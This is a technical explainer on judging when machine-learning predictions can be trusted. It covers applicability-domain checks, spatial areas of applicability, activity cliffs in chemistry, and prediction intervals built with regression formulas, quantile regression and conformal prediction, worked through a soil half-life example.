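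Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, applied the same density check to a model of the work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface. They wanted a typical error no larger than about half the standard deviation of the data. The error reached that level at a score of 0.97, so they rejected surfaces with higher scores, which removed about 5% of some 11 million candidates. In their test, the check wrongly accepted only 0.64% of cases, and nearly all its mistakes were rejections of reliable predictions. However, the cut-off also excluded every training surface with a work function above 7 electronvolts (eV) from the domain, even though the project was looking for extreme values.

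### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often train a model on scattered field samples and then predict a value for every pixel of a map. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, adapted the chemists' applicability domain to this problem. Their area of applicability is the part of the map where the model's cross-validation error should hold on average. In cross-validation, the developer splits the training set into groups called folds, leaves out one fold at a time, trains on the others and records the error on the fold left out.

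The method has five steps:

1. Rescale the features in the usual way, then multiply each one by its importance in the model.
2. Find the distance from the new location to its nearest training case. This is a distance between feature values, such as temperature and rainfall, so two places far apart on the map can be close.
3. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index. It is 0 if a training case has identical feature values, and above 1 if the nearest training case is farther away than two training cases typically are from each other.
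4. Calculate the index for each training case too, but measure to the nearest training case in a different fold.
5. Take the cut-off from the values in step 4, and mask every location on the map whose index is higher.

Step 4 ties the cut-off to the error figure. Cross-validation predicts each case with a model trained without that case's fold, so the relevant distance is to the nearest case outside the fold. A location whose distance is below the cut-off is no more isolated than the cases used to calculate the error figure.

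The 2020 preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?* sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training values. The published version (2021) uses the maximum training value after removing outliers. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026), which applies the method to the Carpathian Mountains, gives this cut-off as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.10 and 0.30, the cut-off would be 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60.

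Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile as the cut-off by simulation. They invented 81 environmental variables for Europe, each a known function of climate, and sampled each one at 25, 50, 75 or 100 random locations, with three repeats. This gave 972 mapping tasks in which they knew the true value at every pixel. With this cut-off, the average difference between the cross-validation error and the true error inside the area was 0.002. In one task with 50 samples and a variable running from 0 to 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside.

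On the same task, weighting the features by importance raised the correlation between the index and the true error from 0.62 to 0.71. Disagreement among the random forest's trees, the usual measure of uncertainty for such maps, followed a quite different pattern from the true error. These results probably overstate how well the method works, as Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge. The invented variables depended entirely on climate, so gaps in the data caused most of the error. Where the features explain less of the outcome, the index will track the error less closely.

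#### How the folds change the area

Field samples are often clustered, in which case the choice of folds changes both the error estimate and the area of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 samples in 50 clusters of ten. With random folds, almost every sample had a close neighbour from its own cluster in another fold, which made it easy to predict, and the cross-validation error was 0.021. When they left out whole clusters, the error rose to 0.039. The true errors inside the corresponding areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area, but the area for random folds was considerably smaller. Using the random-fold error for the whole map therefore claims an accuracy that holds only close to the samples.

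Leaving out large blocks can make the test harder than the real task. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, recommend choosing folds so that the distances between the left-out cases and the training cases match those between the map's pixels and the samples. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) tests the same model of species richness across South America with random folds and with matched folds. The typical error was 24 species with random folds and 33 with matched folds, and the share of variation explained fell from 71% to 47%.

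Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the approach on simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, using four sampling designs, each repeated 100 times. Matched folds gave reliable error estimates in three of the designs. In the fourth, all the samples came from a different region than the one being mapped, and even matched folds made the map look more accurate than it was, because no way of splitting the samples can recreate conditions that none of them covers. Restricting the map to the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true error.

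Meyer and Pebesma themselves point out that one isolated sample counts as much as a dense group, because the index uses only the nearest training case. The CAST software now also counts the training cases within the cut-off distance of each location. It can also fit a curve of cross-validation error against the index and use it to map the expected error at each pixel. The map shows how the expected error grows within the area, which a yes-or-no mask does not show.

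### Testing the check

A check with a sensible cut-off can still fail to separate good predictions from bad ones. The developer should test it on cases that played no part in setting the cut-off:

1. Hold out cases that differ from the training set, such as the latest year's measurements or whole clusters of similar cases.
2. Train the model and fix the cut-off using only the remaining data.
3. Decide in advance how large an error makes a prediction bad.
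4. Run the model and the check on the held-out cases. Compare the errors inside and outside the domain, and report the share of cases flagged.
5. Plot the error against the distance, to see whether it rises steadily and whether it jumps near the cut-off.

The first step matters because a random hold-out contains few unusual inputs. The work-function model of Meng and colleagues had an average error of 0.104 eV on surfaces held out at random, and 0.12 eV when they held out all the surfaces of a material together. When they trained the model only on surfaces with work functions between 2 and 10 eV and tested it on the rest, the error was 1.87 eV. Holding out clusters can also fail, because a clustering algorithm always returns clusters, even from data with no real groups. Schultz and colleagues warn that if the held-out clusters are not distinct enough from the training data, the test cannot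 produce a useful cut-off.

Suppose a developer holds out 1,000 cases, and the model predicts 50 of them badly. The check flags 125 cases, including 30 of the bad ones:

| | Bad prediction | Acceptable prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Accepted | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 flagged predictions (24%) are bad, and the rest are false alarms. That is still far better than chance, since 125 cases picked at random would include about six bad predictions. The check finds 60% of the bad predictions and leaves 20 among the 875 accepted cases. An accepted prediction therefore has a 2.3% chance of being bad, compared with 5% without the check. Whether that reduction is worth 125 referrals depends on how burdensome a referral is and how harmful a bad prediction would be.

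The share of cases flagged has to appear beside the error figures, because a check can achieve a low error on the cases it accepts by rejecting most cases. With only 50 bad cases, the 60% is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

Some common summary measures, such as accuracy, hide all this. The check sorts 885 of the 1,000 cases correctly, but a check that never flags anything would sort 950 correctly. The F1 score has the same flaw when it treats reliable cases as the positives, as in the method of Schultz and colleagues. The check in the table scores 0.94 and a check that accepts everything scores 0.97, so a developer who maximized F1 would choose to accept everything. In their own results, the cut-off with the best F1 score accepted practically every case in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and model. They say that in such cases a user should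 instead choose a cut-off that meets a required precision.

### What comparisons have found

Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared eight methods, one of them in four variants, on seven regression models and five public datasets. The datasets covered house prices in Boston and California, the energy efficiency of buildings, abalone shells and red wine. For each method, they sorted the test cases from the lowest score to the highest and computed a running average of the error. They then measured how many cases the method could accept before that average passed a limit.

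| Method | Average share accepted | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 62% | 48–75% |
| Leverage | 48% | 27–68% |
| Mean distance to 5 nearest cases | 46% | 33–69% |
| Separate Bayesian neural network | 45% | 26–66% |
| Angle to nearest cases | 23% | 5–62% |

Disagreement within an ensemble of the same kind of model performed best on average, but leverage did better on the California data. A Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of values for each weight and so produces a spread of predictions, did better when it made the predictions as well as judging them, accepting 68% of cases. This comparison isn't quite fair, because a more accurate model can accept more cases before reaching the same limit, regardless of how good its check is.

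Khurshid and colleagues split each dataset at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Their benchmark therefore measures how well each method ranks ordinary cases. It provides little evidence about inputs unlike the training data, which are the main reason for having a domain check. Ensembles have an advantage in such a test because the disagreement among their models also reflects the measured values.

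The materials study by Schultz and colleagues is a harder test because it held out whole clusters as well as random cases. They tested four types of model on four sets of materials data and one artificial set. Their density score separated reliable from unreliable predictions better than a naive guess in all 20 combinations, though the margin ranged from 0.08 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they grouped cases with similar scores and judged each group by its typical error, the separation was perfect in 16 of the 20. However, they formed the groups using the score under test and chose the cut-off on the same data, which they acknowledge can exaggerate performance. Even so, the results show that the score predicts the average error of many similar cases much better than the error of a single one.

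A third approach is to train a second model to recognise when the first is wrong. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev did this in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) for models that predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. Their classifier, PROBE, uses the numbers the model computes internally for each atom to estimate the probability that the model's error exceeds a limit. They set the limit at the median training error, which was 1.64 kilocalories per mole for the first model they tested.

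On 3.76 million molecules that neither the model nor PROBE had seen in training, PROBE correctly judged whether the model's prediction was reliable in 71.6% of cases. Always answering "reliable" would have been right for 60%, and classifying the molecules by disagreement within an ensemble of four models, split at the median, was right for only 57.6%. When PROBE assigned its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, it was right 93.2% of the time, but only 23.9% of the molecules met that threshold. PROBE needs less than 1% more computation than a single prediction, whereas an ensemble of four needs four times as much.

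Ensemble disagreement thus did best in one comparison and worse than a constant answer in another. One likely reason is that Mehdi and colleagues trained all four networks on the same data, so the networks tended to make the same mistakes, whereas Khurshid and colleagues trained each member on a different random sample. PROBE was also trained on labelled errors, unlike the ensemble. Mehdi and colleagues expect PROBE to do worse on kinds of chemistry absent from the training data, and leave a test on such molecules to future work. Because the results are so uneven, a developer has to run the test on the model in question rather than rely on someone else's ranking.

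### Do capable models need a domain?

*Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, from the drug-discovery company Variational AI, argues that limits of this kind are unnecessary. Its main example is image recognition. Two photographs of Persian cats are no closer in their pixel values than a photograph of a cat and one of an electric fan, yet a standard network chooses the right label out of 1,000 for 80.9% of images. The network's performance is also unrelated to the distance between an image and the nearest training image. The company adds that a domain is a serious restriction in drug discovery. Chemists might set the limit at a Tanimoto distance of 0.4 or 0.6 from the nearest tested compound, but the vast majority of drug-like molecules lie beyond 0.6 for commonly studied targets.

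Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, give a geometric argument. They define interpolation as predicting inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation as predicting outside it. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a known theorem says that when d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about

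2^(d/2) / d

With 100 features, that is about 11 trillion cases. Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the embeddings that a trained network produces for a large set of photographs and kept only some of their 512 dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. That dropped to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30. Since networks handle images outside the hull well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside it doesn't indicate poor performance.

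*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for some functions of very many variables, if the function and how far the new region extends meet certain conditions. Users rarely know whether a real problem meets them.

A hull that excludes almost every new case is useless as a check, and so is a distance between raw pixels, but these flaws don't imply that the model is equally accurate everywhere. Variational AI's own data on molecules show how much the error can grow with distance from the training set. The company predicted how strongly compounds inhibit 37 kinases, a family of enzymes that many drugs target. Close to the training set, predictions of the concentration needed for inhibition were typically off by a factor of about three. Farther away, the factor grew to 10 and then to about 26. The error rose with distance for every algorithm tested, including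 the company's own deep-learning system, and for every measure of distance it tried with a random forest.

Variational AI accepts this trend and argues that better algorithms and more data will widen the domain. In a later post, *Why is QSAR so far behind other forms of machine learning*, it says that QSAR models extrapolate poorly compared with image models. The argument that domains will widen is compatible with using a domain check. A better model's error curve rises later or more slowly, so the same tolerance gives a larger domain, and if the curve is flat the check is unnecessary. The tolerance depends on the purpose. Variational AI notes that a prediction that is off by a factor of 26 can still distinguish a potent compound from an inactive one, but that error would be far too large for deciding whether a chemical like B in the soil example is persistent.

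A random forest cannot predict values outside the range of its training set because it averages training values, which explains the large error when Meng and colleagues tested theirs on work functions outside its training range. Practical Cheminformatics' *Why Don't Machine Learning Models Extrapolate?* (2025) states that this limit applies to models in general, but it does not apply to linear models. The linear soil model could predict a half-life longer than any in its training set, although the accuracy of that prediction would again have to be measured.

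### Similar molecules with very different activity

A plot of error against distance shows an average trend, but some of the worst errors occur at short distances. An activity cliff is a pair of molecules with similar structures but very different potency. Suppose a training compound blocks an enzyme at 5 nanomolar, and a new compound that differs by one small group needs 5,000. A model that relies on similarity will predict something near 5 for the new compound and be wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The prediction will pass every distance-based check because the new compound is so close to the training compound. Studies cited in *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) found that models are least accurate around activity cliffs.

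Chemical D in the soil example is an extreme case because its distance from A is zero. Adding a feature for D's extra group would separate the two, so the number of cliffs depends on how the chemist describes the molecules. In *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026), the number of cliff pairs in one dataset varied about 50-fold between reasonable descriptions of the same compounds, with the same potency measurements and similarity cut-off.

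The problem remains with learned descriptions. *GraphCliff* (2025) presents a neural network designed for such pairs. Most pairs of molecules have a similarity between 0.9 and 1 in its embeddings, while fingerprint similarities range from about 0.3 to 1, so some cliff pairs have nearly identical embeddings. The network's typical error on cliff compounds was 0.757, about the same as the 0.751 of an older fingerprint-based method.

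A model trained for the purpose can predict some activity cliffs. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) ranks the positions on a molecule by how likely it is that a small change there will have a disproportionate effect. Across 50 biological targets, the ranking scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is a perfect order, and it did about as well on unfamiliar molecular frameworks. A chemist can use it to see which positions need care, but not to predict which change will cause the jump.

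A simpler safeguard is to check the measured values of the nearest training cases as well as their distances. If three close neighbours have potencies of 5, 8 and 4,000 nanomolar, the prediction is suspect however near they are. This works only where the training set contains both sides of the cliff. If the neighbours all have similar values and the new compound is the first to differ, the problem can't be detected from either their distances or their values.

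## Building a prediction interval

A prediction interval shows how far the true half-lives of chemicals A and B in the soil example may lie from the predictions. The leverage check, which both chemicals pass, doesn't show this. Developers can compute an interval from a formula that assumes a particular error distribution, train a model to predict its two ends directly, measure how much the predictions of several plausible models differ, or use the model's errors on cases kept out of training.

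### The formula for linear regression

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* predicts skin cancer mortality from latitude. At 40 degrees north, the 95% prediction interval for a single location runs from 111 to 189 deaths per 10 million people. Enough data could shrink the confidence interval for the average mortality at that latitude almost to zero width, but could not do the same for the prediction interval.

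For linear regression, the two formulas differ by one term:

- Confidence interval for the average: ŷ ± t·s·√h
- Prediction interval for a single case: ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + h)

Here ŷ is the predicted value, s is the standard deviation of the residuals and h is the input's leverage. The multiplier t depends on the stated probability and the number of training cases. The 1 under the square root accounts for the scatter of individual cases around the line, and h accounts for uncertainty in the line's position.

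Suppose the soil model's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.27. With 100 training chemicals and a 90% target, t is 1.66. The confidence interval for A is then 0.90 ± 0.07, and the prediction interval is 0.90 ± 0.45. If someone used the confidence interval as a prediction interval, it would contain the true value for only about 19% of chemicals with A's features.

C's confidence interval, at ±0.21, is three times as wide as A's, but its prediction interval, at ±0.49, is only about 9% wider. The formula assumes that the linear model still holds at C. Leverage measures how far noise in the training data could have tilted the fitted line. If the true relationship bends where x1 is low and x2 is high, the error at C could be any size, and the formula would not reflect it.

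According to Penn State, the formula applies when the input is within the scope of the model, the relationship is linear, and the errors are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance. Normality matters much more for the prediction interval than for the confidence interval, because averaging many cases smooths out non-normal errors, while the error of a single new case comes directly from the error distribution.

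### Quantile regression, Bayesian models and ensembles

Quantile regression drops the assumptions of normal errors and equal spread. A quantile is the value below which a given share of cases fall, so the 5% and 95% quantiles enclose the middle 90%. The developer trains one model to predict each of them. Ordinary regression penalizes the squared error, whereas quantile regression uses the pinball loss. For the 95% quantile, the loss is

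- 0.95 × (y - ŷ) if the true value y is above the prediction ŷ;
- 0.05 × (ŷ - y) if it is below.

This lopsided penalty is smallest when 95% of the cases lie below the line. If a share p of cases lies above the line, raising the line slightly lowers the average penalty by 0.95 × p per unit for those cases and raises it by 0.05 × (1 - p) per unit for the rest. The two changes cancel out at p = 0.05.

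The resulting interval is wider where the data are more scattered. But the fitted quantiles are estimates and can be wrong. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) reports experiments in which intervals from neural networks could fall well short of their stated coverage, while those from a type of random forest were often wider than necessary.

A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over its own coefficients and updates it with the training data. Each plausible set of coefficients gives a prediction, and the spread of these predictions measures the uncertainty. For several kinds of model, the variance of that spread has the same form, as Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show:

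σ²(x) = c² · f(x)ᵀ G f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of features the model associates with the input, and G is essentially the inverse of the training features' covariance matrix. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, the quantity behind leverage. The formula applies to linear regression, Gaussian processes (flexible models that predict from an input's similarity to the training cases) and a common approximation for neural networks, in which f(x) can be the output of the last hidden layer. Apart from the constant c², which the developer has to tune on held-out cases, σ² barely depends on the measured values in the training set. The interval widens with distance from the training data, but it misses the same problems as a distance check on the same features.

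Disagreement within an ensemble, like √h, reflects uncertainty about the average but not the scatter of single cases. A developer therefore has to estimate the noise and add it, because using the disagreement alone would repeat the mistake of treating ±0.07 as a prediction interval.

*Beyond Heuristics* (Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches for someone who already has a finished QSAR model. Bayesian methods and quantile regression usually require retraining, and ensembles require training several models. Bootstrap methods, which refit the model on random resamples of the data, can be slow and give only approximate coverage. None of the four guarantees its stated coverage on finite data.

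### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers that guarantee for any model, as long as the new cases and the calibration cases are exchangeable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the cases with known answers into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
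2. Train the model on the training set alone.
3. Calculate the absolute residual of each calibration case, which is the size of the error regardless of its direction.
4. Sort these residuals and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1) times the target coverage, rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new case, report the interval from ŷ - q to ŷ + q.

Suppose the developer of the soil model has measured half-lives for 99 more chemicals. With a 90% target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. The 90th smallest absolute residual is 0.45, so every interval extends 0.45 on either side of the prediction.

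| Chemical | Prediction | Regression formula, 90% | Conformal, 90% | Conformal, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 to 1.35 | 0.45 to 1.35 | 3 to 22 |
| B | 1.78 | 1.33 to 2.23 | 1.33 to 2.23 | 21 to 170 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.61 to 1.59 | 0.65 to 1.55 | 4 to 35 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.45 to 1.35 | 0.45 to 1.35 | 3 to 22 |

The conformal intervals for C and A have the same width, because step 4 produces a single number for all inputs. The width therefore doesn't reflect C's unusual combination of features. For A and B the two methods agree closely, because the example's residuals fit the regression formula's assumptions. If the errors were skewed or heavy-tailed, the methods would differ, and the conformal coverage would still hold.

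D's true value of 2.6 is far above its interval. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows one case in ten to fall outside and sets no limit on how far.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs only the ranks of the residuals. Take the 99 calibration residuals together with the absolute residual of the new chemical, which nobody knows yet, and imagine sorting all 100 from smallest to largest. If the chemicals are exchangeable, the new residual is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places. (Assume there are no ties. They can only raise the coverage.)

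The interval contains the true value exactly when the new residual is no larger than q, the 90th smallest calibration residual. In that case at most 89 calibration residuals are smaller than the new one, so its place among the 100 is 90th or lower. The probability of that is 90/100. In general,

P(interval contains the true value) = k / (n + 1),

which is at least the target, because k was rounded up, and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

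Step 4 uses n + 1 because the new case also takes a place in the ranking, so the developer has to go slightly further up the list than 90% of the calibration residuals. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n for a 90% target, and only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee.

The proof also shows why the calibration cases must stay out of training. A model fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so the calibration residuals would tend to be too small, and the new residual would no longer be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model, the shape of the error distribution or the model's accuracy. Even a model that predicted soil half-lives at random would get 90% coverage, but its intervals would be too wide to use.

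The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. Once the developer has fixed one calibration set, the true coverage of its intervals is a particular number that is probably not 90%. If the 99 chemicals happen to be easy to predict, q comes out too small and all later intervals are too narrow. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the distribution of this number. For n = 99 and a 90% target, it is a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is

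√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.030,

or about 3 percentage points.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail of this distribution gives the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to low coverage. For the soil model, about 6% of calibration sets would lead to a true coverage below 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically keeps the coverage between 88% and 92%.

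*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that the test set is finite too, so chance also affects the coverage observed in testing. If the developer of the soil model calibrates on 99 chemicals and tests on 100 others, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a result of 85% would not be evidence of a mistake. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeating the split into calibration and test cases many times and checking that the average coverage is close to the target.

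Calibration cases are expensive when each one requires a laboratory measurement. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a trade-off between using more cases for training, which improves the model and narrows the intervals, and using more for calibration, which brings the coverage closer to its target. The original method, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it requires refitting the model for every possible value of the outcome being predicted. Hosni and colleagues use a compromise called aggregated conformal prediction, which combines the results of several random splits. For some of these variants, the stated coverage is expected but not guaranteed by a theorem.

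### Intervals that adapt to difficulty

An interval of constant width is too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. The usual remedy is to divide each residual by an estimate of how difficult the case is. If u(x) is that estimate, the calibration scores become

|y - ŷ| / u(x),

and the interval becomes ŷ ± q·u(x), where q is now the k-th smallest score. The rank argument applies to these scores exactly as it did to the plain residuals, so the average coverage survives even if u(x) is a poor estimate.

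Suppose u(x) is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for C, and the 90th smallest score is 1.9. A's interval shrinks to 0.90 ± 0.38, and C's grows to 1.10 ± 0.76.

The difficulty estimate can come from disagreement within an ensemble, from a second model trained to predict the size of the residual, or from a domain measure such as leverage or the distance to the nearest training cases. None of these determines how wide the interval at C should be. The second model, like the first, has no training data near C. Distance is larger at C, but the calibration set has few chemicals like C from which to estimate how fast the error grows with distance. Angelopoulos and Bates add that models of the residual often perform poorly in practice.

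Jeliazkova and colleagues applied scaled intervals to the QSAR models in VEGA, a downloadable platform for predicting the properties of chemicals. They left these models unchanged and trained separate models on molecular fingerprints to estimate the size of the errors. Across more than 100 models, including classifiers, they report coverage at the stated level. Interval width also correlated strongly with VEGA's applicability domain index, a score from 0 to 1 that combines similarity to the training set with other checks.

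They conclude that conformal prediction makes precise what domain scores only approximate. The correlation supports this for chemicals like those in VEGA's test sets, where they measured it. It is also partly a result of the method, since the second models and the index both use chemical structure. Hosni and colleagues consider it unsafe to assume that an uncertainty estimate replaces a separate domain check, because both the interval and its guarantee depend on new cases resembling the calibration set.

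Romano and colleagues combine conformal prediction with quantile regression. Their method, conformalized quantile regression, starts from the fitted 5% and 95% quantiles, lo(x) and hi(x), and scores each calibration case by

E = max(lo(x) - y, y - hi(x)).

The score is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the fitted interval, counted as positive if the value fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside. If q is the k-th smallest score, the final interval runs from lo(x) - q to hi(x) + q. When the fitted quantiles were too close together, q is positive and widens every interval, and when they were too far apart, q is negative and narrows every interval. For example, with q = 0.1, a fitted interval of 0.6 to 1.1 becomes 0.5 to 1.2.

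In a simulation with noise that varied strongly between inputs, Romano and colleagues compared three methods with a target of 90%:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain residuals | 91.4% | 2.91 |
| Scaled residuals | 91.7% | 2.86 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 91.1% | 1.99 |

Data of this kind favour a method designed for uneven noise, but the method also tended to give shorter intervals across the 11 datasets in their main experiments. Angelopoulos and Bates also prefer it to scaled residuals where possible. Quantile regression directly estimates the quantiles that an interval requires, whereas a difficulty estimate such as a standard deviation need not be proportional to them.

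The guarantee covers both ends of the interval together, so nearly all the misses could fall on one side. For persistence in soil, a value above the interval is the more serious miss. Romano and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates the two ends separately and controls the rate of misses on each side.

### Probabilities and prediction sets for classifiers

A classifier predicts a category, so its uncertainty is a probability for each class. Those probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, of the chemicals given a 70% probability of being persistent, about 70% should be persistent. Many classifiers produce numbers between 0 and 1 that are not calibrated.

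The developer can correct the numbers on a calibration set by learning how often each raw score turns out to be right. Isotonic regression does so with a step function that never decreases, so a higher raw score never gets a lower probability. Venn-ABERS, which Hosni and colleagues use for QSAR classifiers, builds on it and also shows how firmly the calibration data support the answer:

1. Add the new case to the calibration set as if it were not persistent, fit the step function, and read off the probability for the new case, p0.
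2. Do the same as if it were persistent, which gives p1.
3. Report p0 and p1 as the lower and upper probability, or merge them into p1 / (1 - p0 + p1).

If p0 is 0.70 and p1 is 0.78, the merged probability is 0.78/1.08, or 0.72. A wide gap between p0 and p1 means that one extra label changes the answer a lot, usually because few calibration cases have similar scores. Hosni and colleagues explain that the method assumes a higher raw score goes with a higher chance of being persistent.

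The 0.72 describes cases with similar scores, and the probability for chemicals with exactly these features may differ. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that when no exact combination of features recurs, an interval for this second probability that is valid for every possible distribution cannot shrink to zero width, however much data the developer collects.

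Calibrated probabilities can also be useless. If 20% of all chemicals are persistent, a classifier that gives every chemical a 20% probability is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks its predictions by confidence. Recalibrating with a step function that never decreases can merge neighbouring scores, but it can't reverse the order of two wrongly ranked cases.

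For a classifier, conformal prediction gives a prediction set, a list of classes that should include the true one with the stated probability. The score of a calibration case is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true class. As before, the developer takes the k-th smallest score, q. The prediction set for a new case contains every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 - q.

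Jeliazkova and colleagues use the example of skin sensitization, with the classes non-sensitizer, weak sensitizer and strong sensitizer. Suppose q is 0.6, so that a class needs a probability of at least 0.4:

| Non-sensitizer | Weak | Strong | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | weak |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 | weak, strong |
| 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 | empty |

The second set identifies the compound as a sensitizer but does not settle how strong it is. The third is empty because the model is almost evenly divided between the classes, so none reaches 0.4. Jeliazkova and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign that the compound is unlike anything in the calibration set, but that is not the cause here. An empty set cannot contain the true class, so it counts toward the permitted 10% of misses.

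This recipe gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative that adds classes from the most probable downwards until their total probability passes a calibrated cut-off. When the model spreads its probability over many classes, this alternative produces a large set, where the simpler recipe might produce an empty one.

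If 5% of chemicals are strong sensitizers, prediction sets could miss all of them and still reach 90% coverage by covering about 95% of the rest. When classes are very unequal in size, Jeliazkova and colleagues recommend calibrating each class separately, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction.

### Average coverage and coverage for each group

The same problem affects any group of cases. Suppose an interval has 95% coverage for nine tenths of patients and 45% for the remaining tenth. The average is

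0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%,

exactly as stated.

If the developer knows which groups matter, calculating a separate q from each group's calibration cases solves the problem, because the rank argument then holds within each group. However, each q is based on fewer cases. A group that makes up a tenth of the 99 soil chemicals has about ten calibration cases, so its q is the largest of ten residuals, and its true coverage has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

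The calibration groups don't have to be based on the model's features. A chemist who suspected the chemical group in D could calibrate compounds that carry it separately. Their intervals would be very wide, since the chemical group isn't one of the model's features, but they would contain the true half-life about as often as stated. This requires someone to suspect the chemical group first and to have enough measured compounds that carry it.

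A developer might hope to avoid choosing groups by guaranteeing 90% for every possible input. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules this out. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite average width at almost every input. (The exceptions are exact combinations of feature values that recur with some positive probability, which can happen with a few yes-or-no features.)

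A finite dataset almost never contains the exact input for which a prediction is needed. Nearby cases are informative only if the outcome changes smoothly between them and the new input, and no amount of data can prove that it does. The true value could jump at that input, so a method that has to be right in all such situations must allow for a jump of any size.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement of 95% coverage for every group that contains at least a tenth of the population. A simple way to meet it is to raise the average coverage to 99.5%. At most 0.5% of all cases can then be misses, so even if they all fall in one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. These intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. To reach 90% coverage in every such group this way, the soil model would need 99% average coverage, which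 would widen its intervals from ±0.45 to about ±0.70 if the errors are normal.

These results apply only to guarantees that hold for any distribution and any group, so a method can still have nearly even coverage on a particular problem. If the outcome changes smoothly with the features, some methods approach conditional coverage as the data grow. A guarantee restricted to groups of similar patients is also possible without making the intervals useless, though the intervals have to widen as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

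### Judging an interval by coverage and width

Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A method that reports an infinite range for nine cases in ten and an empty one for the tenth has 90% coverage, but its intervals are useless. Real intervals can be nearly as uninformative. Penn State also predicts a student's performance IQ from brain size and height, and for one student the 95% interval runs from 65 to 146, which may be valid but includes almost everyone.

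A developer should therefore compare methods by their average width at similar coverage, on cases not used for training or calibration, because a narrower interval with lower coverage is not an improvement. The interval score combines width and coverage. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, and lower is better. A's interval is 0.9 wide, so it scores 0.9 if the true value is inside. D's true value lies 1.25 above the top of its interval, so its score is 0.9 + 20 × 1.25 = 25.9.

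Average coverage can look adequate even when coverage in one group is too low, so the developer should also calculate coverage within groups. These can be groups that matter to users, such as age bands, or groups defined by interval width. If narrow intervals contain the true value less often than wide ones, the method underestimates the uncertainty of the cases to which it gives narrow intervals.

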